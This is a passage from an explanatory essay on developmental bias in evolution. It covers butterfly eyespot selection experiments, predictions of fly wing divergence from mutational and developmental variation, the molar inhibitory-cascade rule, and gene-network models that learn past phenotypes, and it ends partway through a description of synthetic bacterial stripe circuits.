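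Finally, colchicine acts on the whole bud. A mutation that affected only the cells of the third toe might remove that toe, which the drug almost never does. The experiments therefore show which toes are lost most often when the whole bud is short of cells. Such a shortage may or may not be the most common reason that mutations remove a toe.

### Selecting two eyespots together and in opposite directions

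*Bicyclus anynana* is a small brown African butterfly with a row of eyespots near the edges of its wings. Each eyespot has a white centre, a black ring and a gold outer ring. The eyespots tend to vary together, and when biologists select on one, the others change too, including those on other wing surfaces.

Beldade, Koops and Brakefield (2002), in *Developmental constraints versus flexibility in morphological evolution*, tried to break this link for size by selecting on the two eyespots on the upper side of the forewing. They bred some lines for two large or two small eyespots, and others for one large and one small. Allen, Beldade and colleagues (2008), in *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*, did the same for colour composition, which is how black or gold an eyespot is for its size. They selected on two eyespots on the underside of the hindwing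 and compared the results with those of the size experiment.

Both experiments began with butterflies from the same large laboratory stock. Each had two lines for each of the four directions of selection, plus unselected controls, and selection lasted ten generations. In each generation, the researchers measured about 200 females per line and bred the 35 to 40 most extreme with about 50 randomly chosen males.

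In the table, the rate is the change in an eyespot divided by the total selection applied to it, averaged over the lines and both eyespots. The standard deviations are those of the starting population.

| Trait | Direction of selection | Result after ten generations | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Size | Same | 4–6 standard deviations from controls | 0.33 |
| Size | Opposite | Combinations absent from the starting population | 0.31 |
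| Colour | Same | 2–3 standard deviations from controls | 0.14 |
| Colour | Opposite | No new combinations | 0.02 |

For eyespot size, selection in opposite directions worked about as well as selection in the same direction, but for colour it hardly worked at all. Selection pressure clearly overcame the developmental bias in size, whereas the bias in colour blocked nearly all such change for as long as selection lasted.

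The size bias probably still slowed change toward one small and one large eyespot, but the rates don't show this because they divide by the selection applied. Before selection, the sizes of the two eyespots had a correlation of 0.52. If the two sizes vary equally, this correlation makes the population about 1.8 times as spread out along the line from small–small to large–large as along the line from small–large to large–small. Keeping the most extreme fifth of females therefore applies less selection along the second line.

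The two experiments used different parts of the wing, but selecting for opposite eyespot sizes on the forewing also changed the relative sizes of the two hindwing eyespots that Allen and colleagues later used for colour. In the lines selected for opposite sizes, those relative sizes ended up about two standard deviations away from the unselected controls. So the relative sizes of these hindwing eyespots can change even when selection acts on them only indirectly.

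Salazar-Ciudad criticizes Beldade and colleagues for treating the response in eyespot size as evidence that development did not constrain it and that selection alone could explain the outcome. Development produces the eyespots and their variation, so it also helps explain why selection succeeded. The colour experiment strengthens this point, since similar selection on eyespot colour failed.

### Local signals and shared thresholds

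Allen and colleagues attribute the contrast to how an eyespot forms. Cells at its centre, the focus, release a signal that spreads outwards and weakens with distance. Nearby cells make black pigment where the signal is strong and gold pigment where it is weaker. Each focus has its own signal strength, which largely determines the size of its eyespot. The thresholds at which cells respond determine the colour composition and seem to be the same across much of the wing.

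A simple version of the model shows why this matters. Suppose the signal at distance r from the focus is S·e^(−r/λ), where S is its strength at the focus and λ measures how far it carries. Cells turn black where the signal is above a threshold B, and gold where it is between B and a lower threshold G. The black area then ends at r = λ ln(S/B), and the gold ring ends at r = λ ln(S/G). The width of the gold ring is the difference:

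λ ln(S/G) − λ ln(S/B) = λ ln(B/G)

S cancels out, so a stronger focus enlarges its own eyespot without widening the gold ring. Raising the threshold B widens the gold ring of every eyespot that shares it. In this model, selection can change the foci separately, but making one eyespot blacker and another more golden would require different thresholds in different parts of the wing.

Allen and colleagues tested part of this explanation by damaging the upper forewings of pupae where no eyespot normally grows, which makes an extra eyespot form around the wound. These extra eyespots were blacker in lines selected for two black eyespots than in lines selected for two gold ones, so selection on the underside of the hindwing had also changed how cells responded on the upper forewing. In earlier experiments on size, by contrast, extra eyespots were equally large in lines selected for large and for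 small eyespots.

This is strong evidence that selection changed a threshold over a wide area. It doesn't rule out local changes in thresholds, because the test used only lines in which both eyespots had changed in the same direction.

The explanation also has to account for the many butterflies in the starting population that had one relatively black eyespot and one relatively gold eyespot. Allen and colleagues suggest that small accidents during development caused these differences. If so, the butterflies would not pass the differences on to their offspring, and selecting for them would have no effect.

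Allen and colleagues argue that the correlations alone would not have predicted the contrast, because they were similar for both traits. I think this is less certain. The genetic correlation, which measures how far the same inherited differences affect both eyespots, was 0.58 for size and 0.68 for colour. If the two eyespots are equally heritable, the expected rate of response to opposite selection, as a fraction of the rate for selection in the same direction, is (1 − g)(1 + p) / [(1 + g)(1 − p)], where g is the genetic correlation and p the visible one. For colour, with p = 0.42, this gives a little under a half, but the observed fraction was about a sixth. A genetic correlation of 0.87 would give a sixth, and that is only about 1.3 standard errors above the estimate of 0.68. A more precise estimate might therefore have let researchers predict the failure without knowing how eyespots form.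 This isn't an argument against the developmental explanation, because a shared threshold could itself produce such a high correlation.

Several related species of *Bicyclus* show much the same contrast, with eyespots on the same wing surface differing greatly in size but not in colour composition. Colour composition does differ between species, with relatively black eyespots in *B. analis* and relatively gold ones in *B. buea*. These comparisons extend the evidence well beyond ten generations of one laboratory stock, but nobody knows whether selection ever favoured mismatched colours in these species. If it never did, the absence of mismatched colours is weak evidence about what development allows.

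The link is not universal among butterflies, either. *Physiological Perturbation Reveals Modularity of Eyespot Development in the Painted Lady Butterfly* notes that eyespots can vary widely in colour composition even on the same wing surface. So whatever links the colours in *Bicyclus* is not required for making eyespots.

### What a failed response can establish

Producing butterflies with a new pattern shows that the pattern is possible, whereas a failed response shows only that selection can't easily produce it. The average rate of response to opposite selection on colour was low but above zero, and only three of the eight estimates behind it were statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the small responses were real and continued at the same rate, the lines would need at least sixty generations to move as far as the others did in ten.

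The four lines selected for opposite colours might also have needed a mutation that the researchers never saw in the roughly 8,000 females they measured. If such a mutation were obvious in any female that carried it and arose in one female in 2,800, the chance of missing it in a sample of that size would be about 5 per cent. If it arose in one in a million, the chance would be more than 99 per cent. A large natural population could produce such a mutation repeatedly, so a change that seems impossible in the laboratory might eventually evolve in the wild.

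Allen and colleagues mention other possibilities. The stock may have contained rare variants useful for separating the sizes but, by chance, none for separating the colours. Past selection may have left the two traits with different kinds of genetic correlation, one of which breaks down quickly. Or genes that separate the colours may also reduce survival or fertility, so they would tend to disappear however strongly the researchers selected for them. Starting both experiments from the same stock makes some other explanations unlikely, such as different initial gene frequencies, but it doesn't rule out these three.

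A limit found in one population also need not be permanent. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* notes that patterns of heritable variation can change within a few generations, though it also describes sticklebacks that evolved along their direction of greatest heritable variation for at least four million years. Longer selection in larger populations would help test the limit on eyespot colour, as would a search for mutations that change the threshold around a single eyespot. Finding such a mutation would show that the combination is possible, but a longer search without success would only lower the estimate of how often it arises.

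## Predicting evolution from development in fly wings and mammalian molars

The butterfly experiments lasted ten generations, which is too short to show whether a developmental bias still matters after millions of years. Biologists who want to connect the two timescales usually start from an equation that Russell Lande published in 1979:

Δz = Gβ

Here z is the list of average trait values in a population, and Δz is the change in those averages over one generation. β represents selection and measures how steeply fitness rises with each trait when the other traits stay the same. G is a matrix of heritable genetic variation. Its diagonal entries are variances, which measure how much individuals differ genetically in each trait. The other entries are covariances, which measure how much inherited differences in one trait accompany those in another.

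### How variation turns the response to selection

Suppose wing length and wing width each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. If selection favours longer and wider wings equally, β is (1, 1), so length and width each increase by 1 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. If selection favours longer but narrower wings, β is (1, −1), so length increases by 1 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 and width decreases by 0.2. Selection is equally strong in both cases, but the response is one-ninth as large in the second. If selection acts on length alone, β is (1, 0), so length increases by 1 and width by 0.8, even though wider wings bring no advantage.

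At a covariance of 1, the response to selection for longer and narrower wings is zero, so the bias is an absolute constraint. At 0.99 the response is 0.01, which researchers could easily mistake for zero in a short breeding experiment, as with eyespot colour.

When β is zero, Δz is zero however much variation G contains. Variation in this equation can therefore steer the response to selection but cannot cause change by itself. The same is true of the matching equation for a small step of gradient descent. Real populations also change by random drift, which the equation leaves out. Drift moves trait averages further in directions with more heritable variation, so a bias can affect evolution even without selection.

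G can change the route a population takes and how long it takes without changing where it ends up. Suppose the best wing has length 2 and width 0, measured from the starting averages, and fitness falls off equally on all sides of that peak. With a covariance of 0.8, the population at first becomes both longer and wider, then curves back and slowly approaches (2, 0). With a covariance of 1, length and width can only change by equal amounts, so the population stops at (1, 1), the nearest point to the peak that it can reach. Selection there still favours longer and narrower wings, but the population cannot respond. A population that started at (0, 1) would stop at (0.5, 1.5) instead.

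Development therefore helps determine the endpoint of evolution if it permanently closes off a direction. Mauricio González-Forero's models include such a lasting limit. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, z contains genotypic traits as well as the phenotype, and the formulas for the matrix keep the two consistent with a model of development at every step. The phenotype cannot move to a place that no available genotype would produce, so a population can stop evolving while selection on its phenotype is still strong. This describes a trait well if its rules of development stay the same. If mutations can change those rules, the closed direction may open again, in which case the limit only delays evolution in that direction.

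A milder bias can also affect where a population ends up when there are several peaks, because it may initially steer the population closer to one of them. With a single peak and enough time, the bias should make no difference to the endpoint. By that reasoning, a nine-fold difference in response should have little remaining effect after tens of millions of years.

### Mutation and the divergence of fly wings

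G describes the variation already in a population, which past selection, drift and migration have influenced. A second matrix, M, describes the new variation that mutation adds each generation. To estimate M, biologists keep many small inbred lines under conditions that weaken selection, let mutations accumulate, and measure how much the lines diverge. If a trait has no effect on fitness, G should eventually be proportional to M, but in practice the two can differ. *Disentangling variational bias* (Cai, Melo and Des Marais, 2025) describes a population of the fruit fly *Drosophila serrata* in which variation is more evenly spread in G than in M, as it would be if selection had weakened a bias in the variation supplied by mutation.

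Houle, Bolstad and colleagues (2017), in *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution*, compared both matrices with long-term evolution. They measured wing size and 20 independent aspects of wing shape by locating 12 points where veins meet on more than 50,000 wings. About 12,000 wings came from mutation lines of *Drosophila melanogaster* and about 17,000 from a single Florida population of the same species. The other 21,000 came from 117 species and subspecies, nearly all in the fruit-fly family, whose last common ancestor lived about 40 million years ago. The researchers used these 21,000 wings to estimate R, a matrix of how fast species have diverged.

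They then measured the variance in each matrix along the same set of directions in shape space. Along one direction, for example, two veins might move apart while a third shifts towards the tip. On logarithmic scales, the slope of divergence against mutational variance was 1.02, and mutational variance accounted for 92 per cent of the differences in divergence. Wing shape had diverged about ten times as fast along directions with ten times as much mutational variance.

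Despite this seemingly excellent evidence that the supply of variation sets the direction of evolution, the wings have evolved far too slowly for a simple version of that account. Mutation produces as much variance in 187 generations as evolution produced in a million years, or roughly ten million generations. The wings diverged at less than a ten-thousandth of the rate expected from drift alone. Selection also seems to have enough variation to work with, since breeders can change wing shape by several genetic standard deviations in a few tens of generations.

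Houle and colleagues compared their results with nine models of evolution, four of which are in the table. The exponent is the slope each model predicts for the relationship between mutational variance and divergence.

| Model | Rate of divergence | Exponent | Resemblance of close relatives |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Drift without selection | High | 1 | High |
| Selection whose direction fluctuates | High | 2 | High |
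| Best form wanders slowly without limit | Low | About 0 | High |
| Best form wanders around a fixed centre, at an intermediate speed | Low | 0 to 1 | Low |
| *Observed in fly wings* | *Low* | *About 1* | *High* |

The exponent depends on how heritable variance affects divergence under each process. Drift spreads lineages apart in proportion to their heritable variance, which gives an exponent of 1. If selection varies at random, Δz = Gβ makes each change proportional to the heritable variance, so the spread among lineages grows with the square of that variance, and the exponent is 2. If populations keep up with a slowly moving optimum, their divergence hardly depends on how much variation they have, so the exponent is near 0. None of the nine models predicted all three features of the fly wings.

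### The dispute over the slope

The exponent of about 1 depends on which directions are compared. In *Fly wing evolution explained by a neutral model with mutational pleiotropy*, Jiang and Zhang (2020) pointed out that Houle and colleagues had taken their directions from the average of M and R, which favours directions the two matrices share. Jiang and Zhang tested this 2017 method on simulated wing evolution. It gave a slope close to 1 whatever the true slope was, and a correlation above 0.6 even when the true correlation was zero. When they reanalysed the real wings using directions from M alone, the slope fell to 0.54. With that slope, ten times as much mutational variance would mean only about three and a half times as much divergence.

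Houle and two colleagues replied the same year. According to the summary on Houle's *Publications* page, they confirmed the bias in their own method but found that Jiang and Zhang's was biased too. One reason could be that errors in estimating M make it look too large along some of its own main directions and too small along others, which flattens the slope. Jiang and Zhang had judged this error too small to matter. Houle's group proposed taking the directions from a third, independent matrix and reported that doing so upheld the 2017 conclusions.

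The dispute leaves the exponent less certain than the relation itself. An exponent near 1 would fit drift acting on whatever variation is usable, while one near 0.5 would mean that something holds back evolution more in the most variable directions than in others. *Conserved wing shape variation across biological scales unveils dialectical relationships* reports an exponent of 0.80 between G and the divergence of populations, but with a standard error of 0.16, 1 is well within the margin of error.

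### Separating mutation from development

M has another limitation for studying development, because some genes mutate more often than others. Suppose that mutations in one gene lengthen the wing, mutations in another widen it by the same amount, and the first gene mutates ten times as often. M would then show ten times as much new variance in length as in width, although development responds equally to both kinds of mutation. M reflects both developmental bias and mutation bias, which makes some genetic changes more common than others, so Cai and colleagues distinguish the two.

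A fly's left and right wings have the same genes and practically the same environment, so random differences between them come from small accidents of development. Rohner and Berger (2023), in *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution*, measured both wings of 87 males of the black scavenger fly *Sepsis punctum*. They measured each wing twice to account for measurement error and removed the effects of wing size. This gave them a matrix, D, which describes the directions in which developmental accidents most often change wing shape.

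D accounted for 77 per cent of the differences in divergence across 36 species and subspecies of this fly's family. It also accounted for 76 per cent of the differences in mutational variance in *Drosophila melanogaster*, whose family separated from that of *Sepsis* about 64 million years ago. The second result is more informative about development, because unequal mutation rates cannot explain why one fly's two wings differ, yet mutations in *D. melanogaster* changed wings in much the same directions as those differences. Much of the pattern in M therefore probably comes from development.

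D predicted divergence among fruit flies less well, accounting for only 38 per cent of the differences. All of these percentages come from comparing just 12 directions on a single organ. Still, the relation held when Rohner and Berger (2025), in *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*, extended the comparison to 933 species and 185 million years of evolution. They took many of the wing shapes from published drawings, which agreed closely with photographs of the same species. Divergence among families correlated at 0.87 with D and 0.89 with M. The slopes were about 0.6 and 0.7, so more variable directions had diverged more, but less than proportionally.

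Few organs come in such convenient pairs, so Cai and colleagues suggest other methods. Biologists can raise genetically identical animals in the same conditions and measure how they still differ. They can also disturb development in many small, random ways, so that the results reflect the developing system rather than one particular disturbance. For a few very well-understood systems, including mammalian teeth, a computer model can simulate the disturbances.

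All these methods measure present-day development, which past selection may have changed.

### Why the wings might follow the bias so slowly

Rohner and Berger favour the view that selection shaped both development and divergence. Suppose wings work badly when two veins are too far apart. Selection would stop species from evolving such wings, and might eventually also favour developmental systems that seldom produce them. Development and divergence would then match because they share a cause, even if development never limited what selection could do.

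Two of Rohner and Berger's results count against the idea that developmental bias acts as a simple constraint on evolution. First, they found a weak negative correlation (−0.23) between how fast wings changed on a branch of the evolutionary tree and how closely that change followed the directions D favours. This was well below the correlation they obtained by simulating drift-like evolution, and it should have been positive if a shortage of variation slows evolution in some directions. Second, in their 2023 study of *Sepsis punctum*, the differences between northern and southern populations followed D only moderately, and the effects of temperature on wing shape did not follow it detectably. Bias should matter most over such short periods, before selection has had time to overcome it. Wing width seems to have adapted to climate fairly freely.

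The evidence that selection reshaped development is more indirect. Wing shape changes with wing size in a similar way across many flies, and this shared pattern lies along the main directions of both D and R. Selection for the right shape at each size could explain this pattern. But after Rohner and Berger removed the effect of size, the correlations with divergence were still around 0.8. Theoretical models also differ on how easily selection can reshape the effects of mutations. *Developmental lines of least resistance predict standing genetic covariation* reports a similar resemblance between D and G, with the same two possible explanations, in the shape of a leg segment that insects use to dig breeding tunnels.

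Jiang and Zhang propose a simpler model, in which wing shape is neutral, at least within limits. Many mutations that change the wing also affect other traits, a property called pleiotropy, and selection removes most of these mutations because they harm those other traits. If only one wing mutation in ten thousand were harmless elsewhere, wings would evolve ten thousand times more slowly than M suggests, but they would still drift in the directions that the harmless mutations most often produce. Close relatives would also stay alike, because nothing would pull every lineage back to the same wing shape.

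Houle and colleagues had considered this possibility in 2017 but thought it implausible, because an exponent of 1 requires the harmful share of mutational variation to be about the same in every direction. Jiang and Zhang dropped that requirement in their model. Directions with more mutational variance probably depend on more genes, which affect more other traits, so a smaller share of the mutations would be harmless. This gives an exponent below 1, as they found in their reanalysis.

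Tests for the harmful side effects have produced different results. Rohner and Berger compared 71 genetic lines of *Sepsis punctum* and found no relation between wing shape and survival, lifespan or other components of fitness, though they note that the experiment could have missed subtle effects. Brändén and De Lisle (2026), in *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, ran a larger test on *Drosophila melanogaster*, with 2,110 parents and more than 91,000 offspring. Flies with unusual wing shapes had fewer offspring than their competitors, and the effect was about ten times stronger in males. Brändén and De Lisle think the results differ because the *Sepsis* experiment did not measure males' success in competing for mates.

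They attribute the effect mainly to pleiotropy. Their flies had lived in laboratory vials for more than 500 generations, where flying well should hardly matter. Flies that lacked certain wing veins also did no worse than others, but there were only 29 of them, so a sizeable disadvantage could have gone undetected.

In Brändén and De Lisle's model, selection of this strength can account for 40 million years of slow evolution if the effective population size, which determines the strength of drift, is about 140. The upper limit of their estimate is close to 5,000, while some estimates for *Drosophila melanogaster* exceed a million. In the model, a lineage also loses half of any departure from the best wing within about 4,000 generations, too quickly for close relatives to stay as alike as they are. The model's speed of return doesn't depend on G, whereas under Δz = Gβ a population returns faster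 in directions with more heritable variation. If the model included this effect, G would cancel out and species would spread equally in all directions.

The selection measurements are more useful than the model for explaining why wings vary more in some directions than in others. Selection was strongest against departures in the directions in which wings vary most. If selection alone determined how much wings vary, they should vary least in those directions. Brändén and De Lisle conclude that development is more likely the main cause of the differences.

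Selection on size alone may be enough to slow the evolution of wing shape. Cai (2026), in *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings*, simulated populations in which selection acted only on wing size, while mutations affected size and 24 shape traits together according to the measured M. The shapes diverged in the directions that M favours, but about a hundred times more slowly than without selection, because selection removed mutations that changed size too much, along with their effects on shape. Real wings evolve about a hundred times more slowly still, which stronger selection or mutations' effects on traits outside the wing might explain. In real flies, wing size has unusually little heritable variation for the amount of mutation affecting it, as expected if selection acts most strongly on size.

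The simulations also give some evidence against the idea that selection shaped the variation. When Cai made selection favour the same trait combinations as mutation does, G stayed as concentrated in a few directions as M, but in real fruit flies G is more evenly spread. This evidence is tentative, because estimates of M are imprecise and both kinds of selection could act together.

In Cai's model and in Jiang and Zhang's, selection determines how fast traits evolve and mutational bias determines the direction. Both models require that bias to persist for tens of millions of years. *Bridging developmental and statistical approaches to variation and evolution* shows why a conserved developmental system would produce the alignment, but does not settle why the system stays conserved. If selection conserves it, Rohner and Berger's explanation would also be partly right.

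### Predicting the third molar from the first two

In the fly studies, researchers inferred a bias from measurements of variation, without needing to know how a wing forms. In 2007, Kathryn Kavanagh, Alistair Evans and Jukka Jernvall instead started from an experiment on how mouse teeth grow. A mouse's three molars form in order from front to back. When the researchers grew the tooth tissue in culture and cut the rear part away from the first molar, the second molar began to form earlier and grew larger. The first molar therefore seems to inhibit the ones behind it, while other signals promote their growth. The researchers called this an inhibitory cascade.

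Their rule for tooth size follows from one further assumption. Let M1, M2 and M3 be the areas of the three molars, which have nothing to do with the matrix M. The balance between promotion and inhibition determines how much larger or smaller the second molar is than the first, and the model assumes that the third differs from the second by the same amount:

M3 − M2 = M2 − M1

Adding M2 to both sides and dividing by M1 gives the rule:

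M3/M1 = 2(M2/M1) − 1

If the second molar is 0.8 times the size of the first, the third should be 0.6 times the size of the first. If the second is 1.2 times as large as the first, the third should be 1.4 times as large. If the second is half the size of the first, the third should disappear. The second molar should make up a third of the total molar area, whatever the balance of signals.

Inhibition could also make each molar a fixed proportion of the one before it, instead of making size change in equal steps. If the second molar is 0.8 times the size of the first, the third would be 0.64 times that size under fixed proportions and 0.6 under equal steps, a difference that is hard to detect in a sample of real teeth. If the second molar is half the size of the first, equal steps would leave no third molar, while fixed proportions would leave one a quarter the size of the first. Species with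 small rear molars therefore provide the better test.

Kavanagh and colleagues compared the rule with molar proportions in 29 species of mice, rats and their close relatives, and the proportions fell near the predicted line. Dividing the sizes of the second and third molars by the size of the first creates some correlation automatically, because a small first molar raises both ratios. But if the three sizes varied independently and by similar amounts, the slope would be only about 0.5 rather than the predicted 2. The rodent data are therefore good evidence that molar sizes are linked, and the culture experiment suggests a mechanism.

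The rule is less reliable in other mammals. In bears, the second lower molar is usually the largest of the three, which is impossible if size changes by equal steps. Charles Roseman and Lucas Delezene concluded in 2019 that the model is a poor predictor of how molar sizes vary together. Where the proportions do fit, selection could also have contributed, since a row of teeth that changes steadily in size may also chew well. *Combined certainty and uncertainty across development frees phenotypic variation in evolution* (2023) notes that biologists came to treat the molar rule as an example of development guiding evolution along a particular path, but that it remains unknown how development and selection together produce the variation in molar size.

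The rule's prediction is so specific that its failures are easy to recognise. A weaker rule might only exclude teeth in which the second molar is the largest or smallest of the three. If the second molar were 0.8 times the size of the first, the weaker rule would allow a third molar of any size below 0.8 times the first. A third molar 0.3 times the size of the first would therefore fit the weaker rule but contradict the specific one.

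Taken literally, the rule permits only proportions on a single line, and bears are a counterexample. A weaker version treats the line as the direction in which molar proportions vary most easily, so bears' proportions are possible but should be harder to evolve. This version still doesn't predict whether a lineage's rear molars will grow or shrink, which may depend on diet. Breeding mice for smaller third molars would test it directly. If the variation lies mostly along the line, the second molar should also shrink relative to the first, by about half as much as the third does.

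## Gene networks that make formerly useful variants more likely

Rohner and Berger suspect that selection on fly wings also changed how the wings develop, though they call selection's role in the evolution of developmental bias highly controversial. In 2018 Tobias Uller, Armin Moczek, Richard Watson, Paul Brakefield and Kevin Laland argued more boldly that bias and selection are compatible explanations, because development supplies the variants, selection sorts them, and over many generations selection also alters what development supplies. They also claimed that past selection can make new variants more likely to be useful. Arthur's developmental drive, by contrast, favours whatever changes development makes easily, whether they are good or bad.

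*Developmental bias and evolution*, Uller's short summary of the 2018 paper, gives the example of water that tends to become more acidic as it warms. A population that repeatedly adapts to both conditions may evolve connections between the traits that help in warm water and those that help in acidic water. A random mutation that changes one set of traits will then tend to change the other too. If the next warm period also brings acidity, such mutants will have an early advantage.

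Natural selection cannot favour a mutation for its future benefit, so the claim that gene networks evolve to make formerly useful variants more likely needs a mechanism that works through present benefits alone.

### How present advantages connect genes

Genes carry the instructions for making proteins, and some of those proteins raise or lower the activity of other genes. A gene regulatory network is a set of genes that affect one another in this way. In a simple model, each gene i has an activity sᵢ, which is +1 if the gene is active and −1 if it is not. A number wᵢⱼ describes the effect of gene j on gene i, and the total input to gene i is the sum of these effects:

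hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ

A positive total switches the gene on and a negative total switches it off. Development in this model means applying the rule repeatedly until nothing changes.

Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, explain how selection can change the connections without foresight. Suppose the present environment favours high activity in genes 1 and 2. A mutation that slightly increases w₁₂ raises gene 1's activity when gene 2 is active, which helps immediately. If the environment then changes to favour low activity in both genes, the same connection lowers gene 1's activity when gene 2 is inactive, which helps again. If environments usually favour opposite activities in the two genes, a negative connection helps instead.

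If an environment favours the activities ξ₁ and ξ₂, selection pushes the connection w₁₂ in the direction of their product, ξ₁ξ₂. Over many environments, the connection comes to reflect how often selection favoured the two activities together. Hebbian learning is a similar rule for brain cells, often summarised as "neurons that fire together wire together".

Gradient descent calculates its changes from the error, while selection can act only on random mutations. But Watson and colleagues point out that, for small changes to one connection at a time, both favour changes in the same direction. So the comparison with machine learning is more than an analogy, at least for this kind of model.

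### A network that stores two patterns

In a hypothetical example, four traits are each controlled by one gene, and past environments favoured either (+,+,−,−) or its opposite, (−,−,+,+). In both patterns, traits 1 and 2 share one sign, and traits 3 and 4 share the other. Selection would therefore make the connections within each pair, w₁₂ and w₃₄, positive and the connections between the pairs negative. For simplicity, every connection has a magnitude of 1 and no gene acts on itself.

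Suppose development instead starts from (+,−,−,−), which differs from the first pattern only in trait 2. That trait receives +1 from trait 1, because the connection is positive and trait 1 is active. It also receives +1 from each of traits 3 and 4, because a negative connection from an inactive trait gives a positive input. The total is +3, so trait 2 switches on. The other three traits stay as they are, and the adult has the pattern (+,+,−,−).

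The outcome depends only on how many of the starting traits match the first pattern:

| Starting traits matching (+,+,−,−) | Number of starting states | Adult pattern |
|---:|---:|---|
| 4 | 1 | (+,+,−,−) |
| 3 | 4 | (+,+,−,−) |
| 2 | 6 | Either |
| 1 | 4 | (−,−,+,+) |
| 0 | 1 | (−,−,+,+) |

Ten of the 16 starting states settle into the nearer stored pattern. The other six are ties, and the trait that updates first decides them. From (+,−,+,−), for example, trait 1 has an input of −1 and trait 2 an input of +1, so both are due to switch. If trait 1 goes first, the network ends at (−,−,+,+), and if trait 2 goes first it ends at (+,+,−,−). (If all four traits updated at the same moment, the network would swing between (+,−,+,−) and its opposite for ever.)

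If all 16 patterns were equally common among adults, 2 in 16 adults would have one of these two. With this network, every adult has one of them, and each appears about half the time.

The connections also change the effects of mutation. Without them, getting from (+,+,−,−) to (−,−,+,+) would take four separate changes, and the intermediate forms might do badly. With them, changing one starting trait has no effect on the adult, but changing two gives an even chance of switching all four. The connections therefore make the organism more resistant to small disturbances and more likely to switch between two formerly useful forms.

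This network is a case of pure restriction, since 14 of the 16 patterns never last into adulthood and the other two are equally common. It can become a case of direction if each trait also receives a lasting push towards its starting value, with a strength that varies between embryos. A lone mismatched trait receives a combined opposing input of 3 from the other traits, so it keeps its starting value only in embryos where its own push is stronger than 3. If few embryos have pushes that strong, patterns like (+,−,−,−) become rare instead of impossible.

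### New combinations and overfitting

Watson, Wagner and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"*, simulated the evolution of gene networks. Selection built up connections that stored several formerly favoured phenotypes. The networks could then recreate those phenotypes without further selection, or when a new environment partly resembled an old one.

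A store of old phenotypes is useful if old environments come back. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues asked in *How evolution learns to generalise* (2017) whether evolved networks could also produce new phenotypes suited to environments the population had never met. Their simulated organism loosely resembled an insect with four features, such as a pair of front wings. Each feature depended on four traits, which had the pattern (+,+,−,−) if the feature was present and (−,−,+,+) if it was absent. The four features could be present or absent in any combination, giving 16 phenotypes. They counted each phenotype and its opposite as one, leaving a class of eight, and selected for three of these in turn.

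The simulation followed one average genotype, whose starting activities mutated quickly and whose connections mutated slowly. It kept a mutation only if it raised fitness in the current environment. Kouvaris and colleagues then ran each evolved network from 5,000 random starting states and counted how often each adult phenotype appeared, to find out which ones development had become likely to produce.

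The result depended strongly on how long each environment lasted:

| Generations before the environment changed | What development mainly produced |
|---:|---|
| 2 | One compromise phenotype that no environment had favoured |
| 40,000 | All three past phenotypes and, less often, three new ones |
| 2 million | The first two phenotypes favoured |
| 4 million | The first phenotype favoured |

When the environment changed very rapidly, the networks evolved a compromise in which each feature took the state that most of the three environments favoured. When it changed very slowly, development became so fixed on the first phenotype that it could hardly respond to the next environment. At intermediate speeds the networks produced new and potentially useful combinations of features, but they did not produce all eight members of the class at any speed.

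The obstacle was overfitting, which in machine learning means fitting the peculiarities of the training examples and so doing worse on new ones. At first, the networks became better at producing both the three past phenotypes and the rest of the class. Later, they kept improving on the past phenotypes but got worse at the others.

Traits within a feature had the same relation in all three environments, so selection pushed the connection between them in the same direction each time. Two separate features, though, cannot match in exactly half of three environments. If they matched in two and differed in one, selection pushed the connection between them one way twice and the other way once, for a net push a third as strong as the one within a feature. The resulting connection reflects a coincidence, and it makes other combinations of the two features harder to produce.

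Kouvaris and colleagues tested three machine-learning remedies for overfitting. Random noise in the environments slowed the overfitting but did not prevent it. A fitness cost proportional to the square of each connection's strength stopped the decline, but the networks still could not produce at least one phenotype in the class. A cost proportional to strength also stopped the decline, and the networks produced every phenotype in the class.

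The two penalties affect weak connections differently. A squared penalty almost vanishes as a connection approaches zero, so coincidental connections shrink but survive. A proportional penalty is the same for each unit of strength however weak the connection is, so a connection disappears if the benefit of each unit is smaller than the penalty. At the right level, a proportional penalty removes the coincidental connections between features and leaves the reliable ones within them. The networks generalized perfectly at a level of 0.22 but stored nothing useful at 0.4.

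Better variants also led to faster adaptation. When Kouvaris and colleagues froze the connections and let only the starting activities evolve, populations with noisy environments or a penalty on connections generally reached new targets sooner than the controls. If development couldn't produce a target, the population hadn't reached it after 2,500 generations. The model therefore showed both kinds of bias, because development delayed adaptation when it made the necessary variants rare and stopped it when it made them impossible.

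These simulations are strong evidence that the mechanism can work without foresight. They also don't need competition between lineages that differ in how well they adapt, since only one genotype exists at a time. But the proportional cost succeeded partly because the environments consisted of independent features. If the useful combinations had involved subtle links between features, the same cost could have removed connections worth keeping. It is also unclear whether connections between real genes reduce fitness enough, or in the right way, to have this effect.

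A second worry is that the models borrow too much from artificial neural networks, for instance by letting gene activities be negative. *How to fit in* reports simulations without negative gene concentrations, in which cells sometimes evolved suitable responses to combinations of conditions that their ancestors had never experienced. In *Phenotypes to remember*, Szilágyi, Szabó and colleagues (2020) examine how many past phenotypes a network of a given size can hold and how well those phenotypes survive damage to the network.

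Draghi and Whitlock (2012) got less encouraging results when they simulated populations with phenotypic plasticity, meaning that the same genes produce different forms in different environments. When the best values of two traits rose and fell together, these populations evolved so that mutations tended to change both traits together, much as Uller would expect. But they did not respond to selection much faster than populations that had evolved in a constant environment. The genetic correlations between traits also changed quickly, so a bias acquired in this way might not last.

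### Two circuits with the same stripe

Evidence from living cells is harder to get, because a network's effects in an embryo are difficult to separate from everything else. Schaerli, Jiménez and colleagues (2018), in *Synthetic circuits reveal how mechanisms of gene regulatory networks constrain evolution*, avoided this problem by building two three-gene networks that respond to the sugar arabinose and putting them into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. On a plate where the sugar's concentration falls with distance, both networks make the bacteria glow green only at medium concentrations, which produces a stripe. Embryos use similar stripes of gene activity to lay out the body.

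The networks make the stripe in different ways. In the first network, one gene represses the green gene where sugar is high and another represses it where sugar is low, so the green gene stays on in the middle. In the second network, sugar leads to both activation and repression of the green gene, and at medium concentrations activation has begun but repression is still weak.

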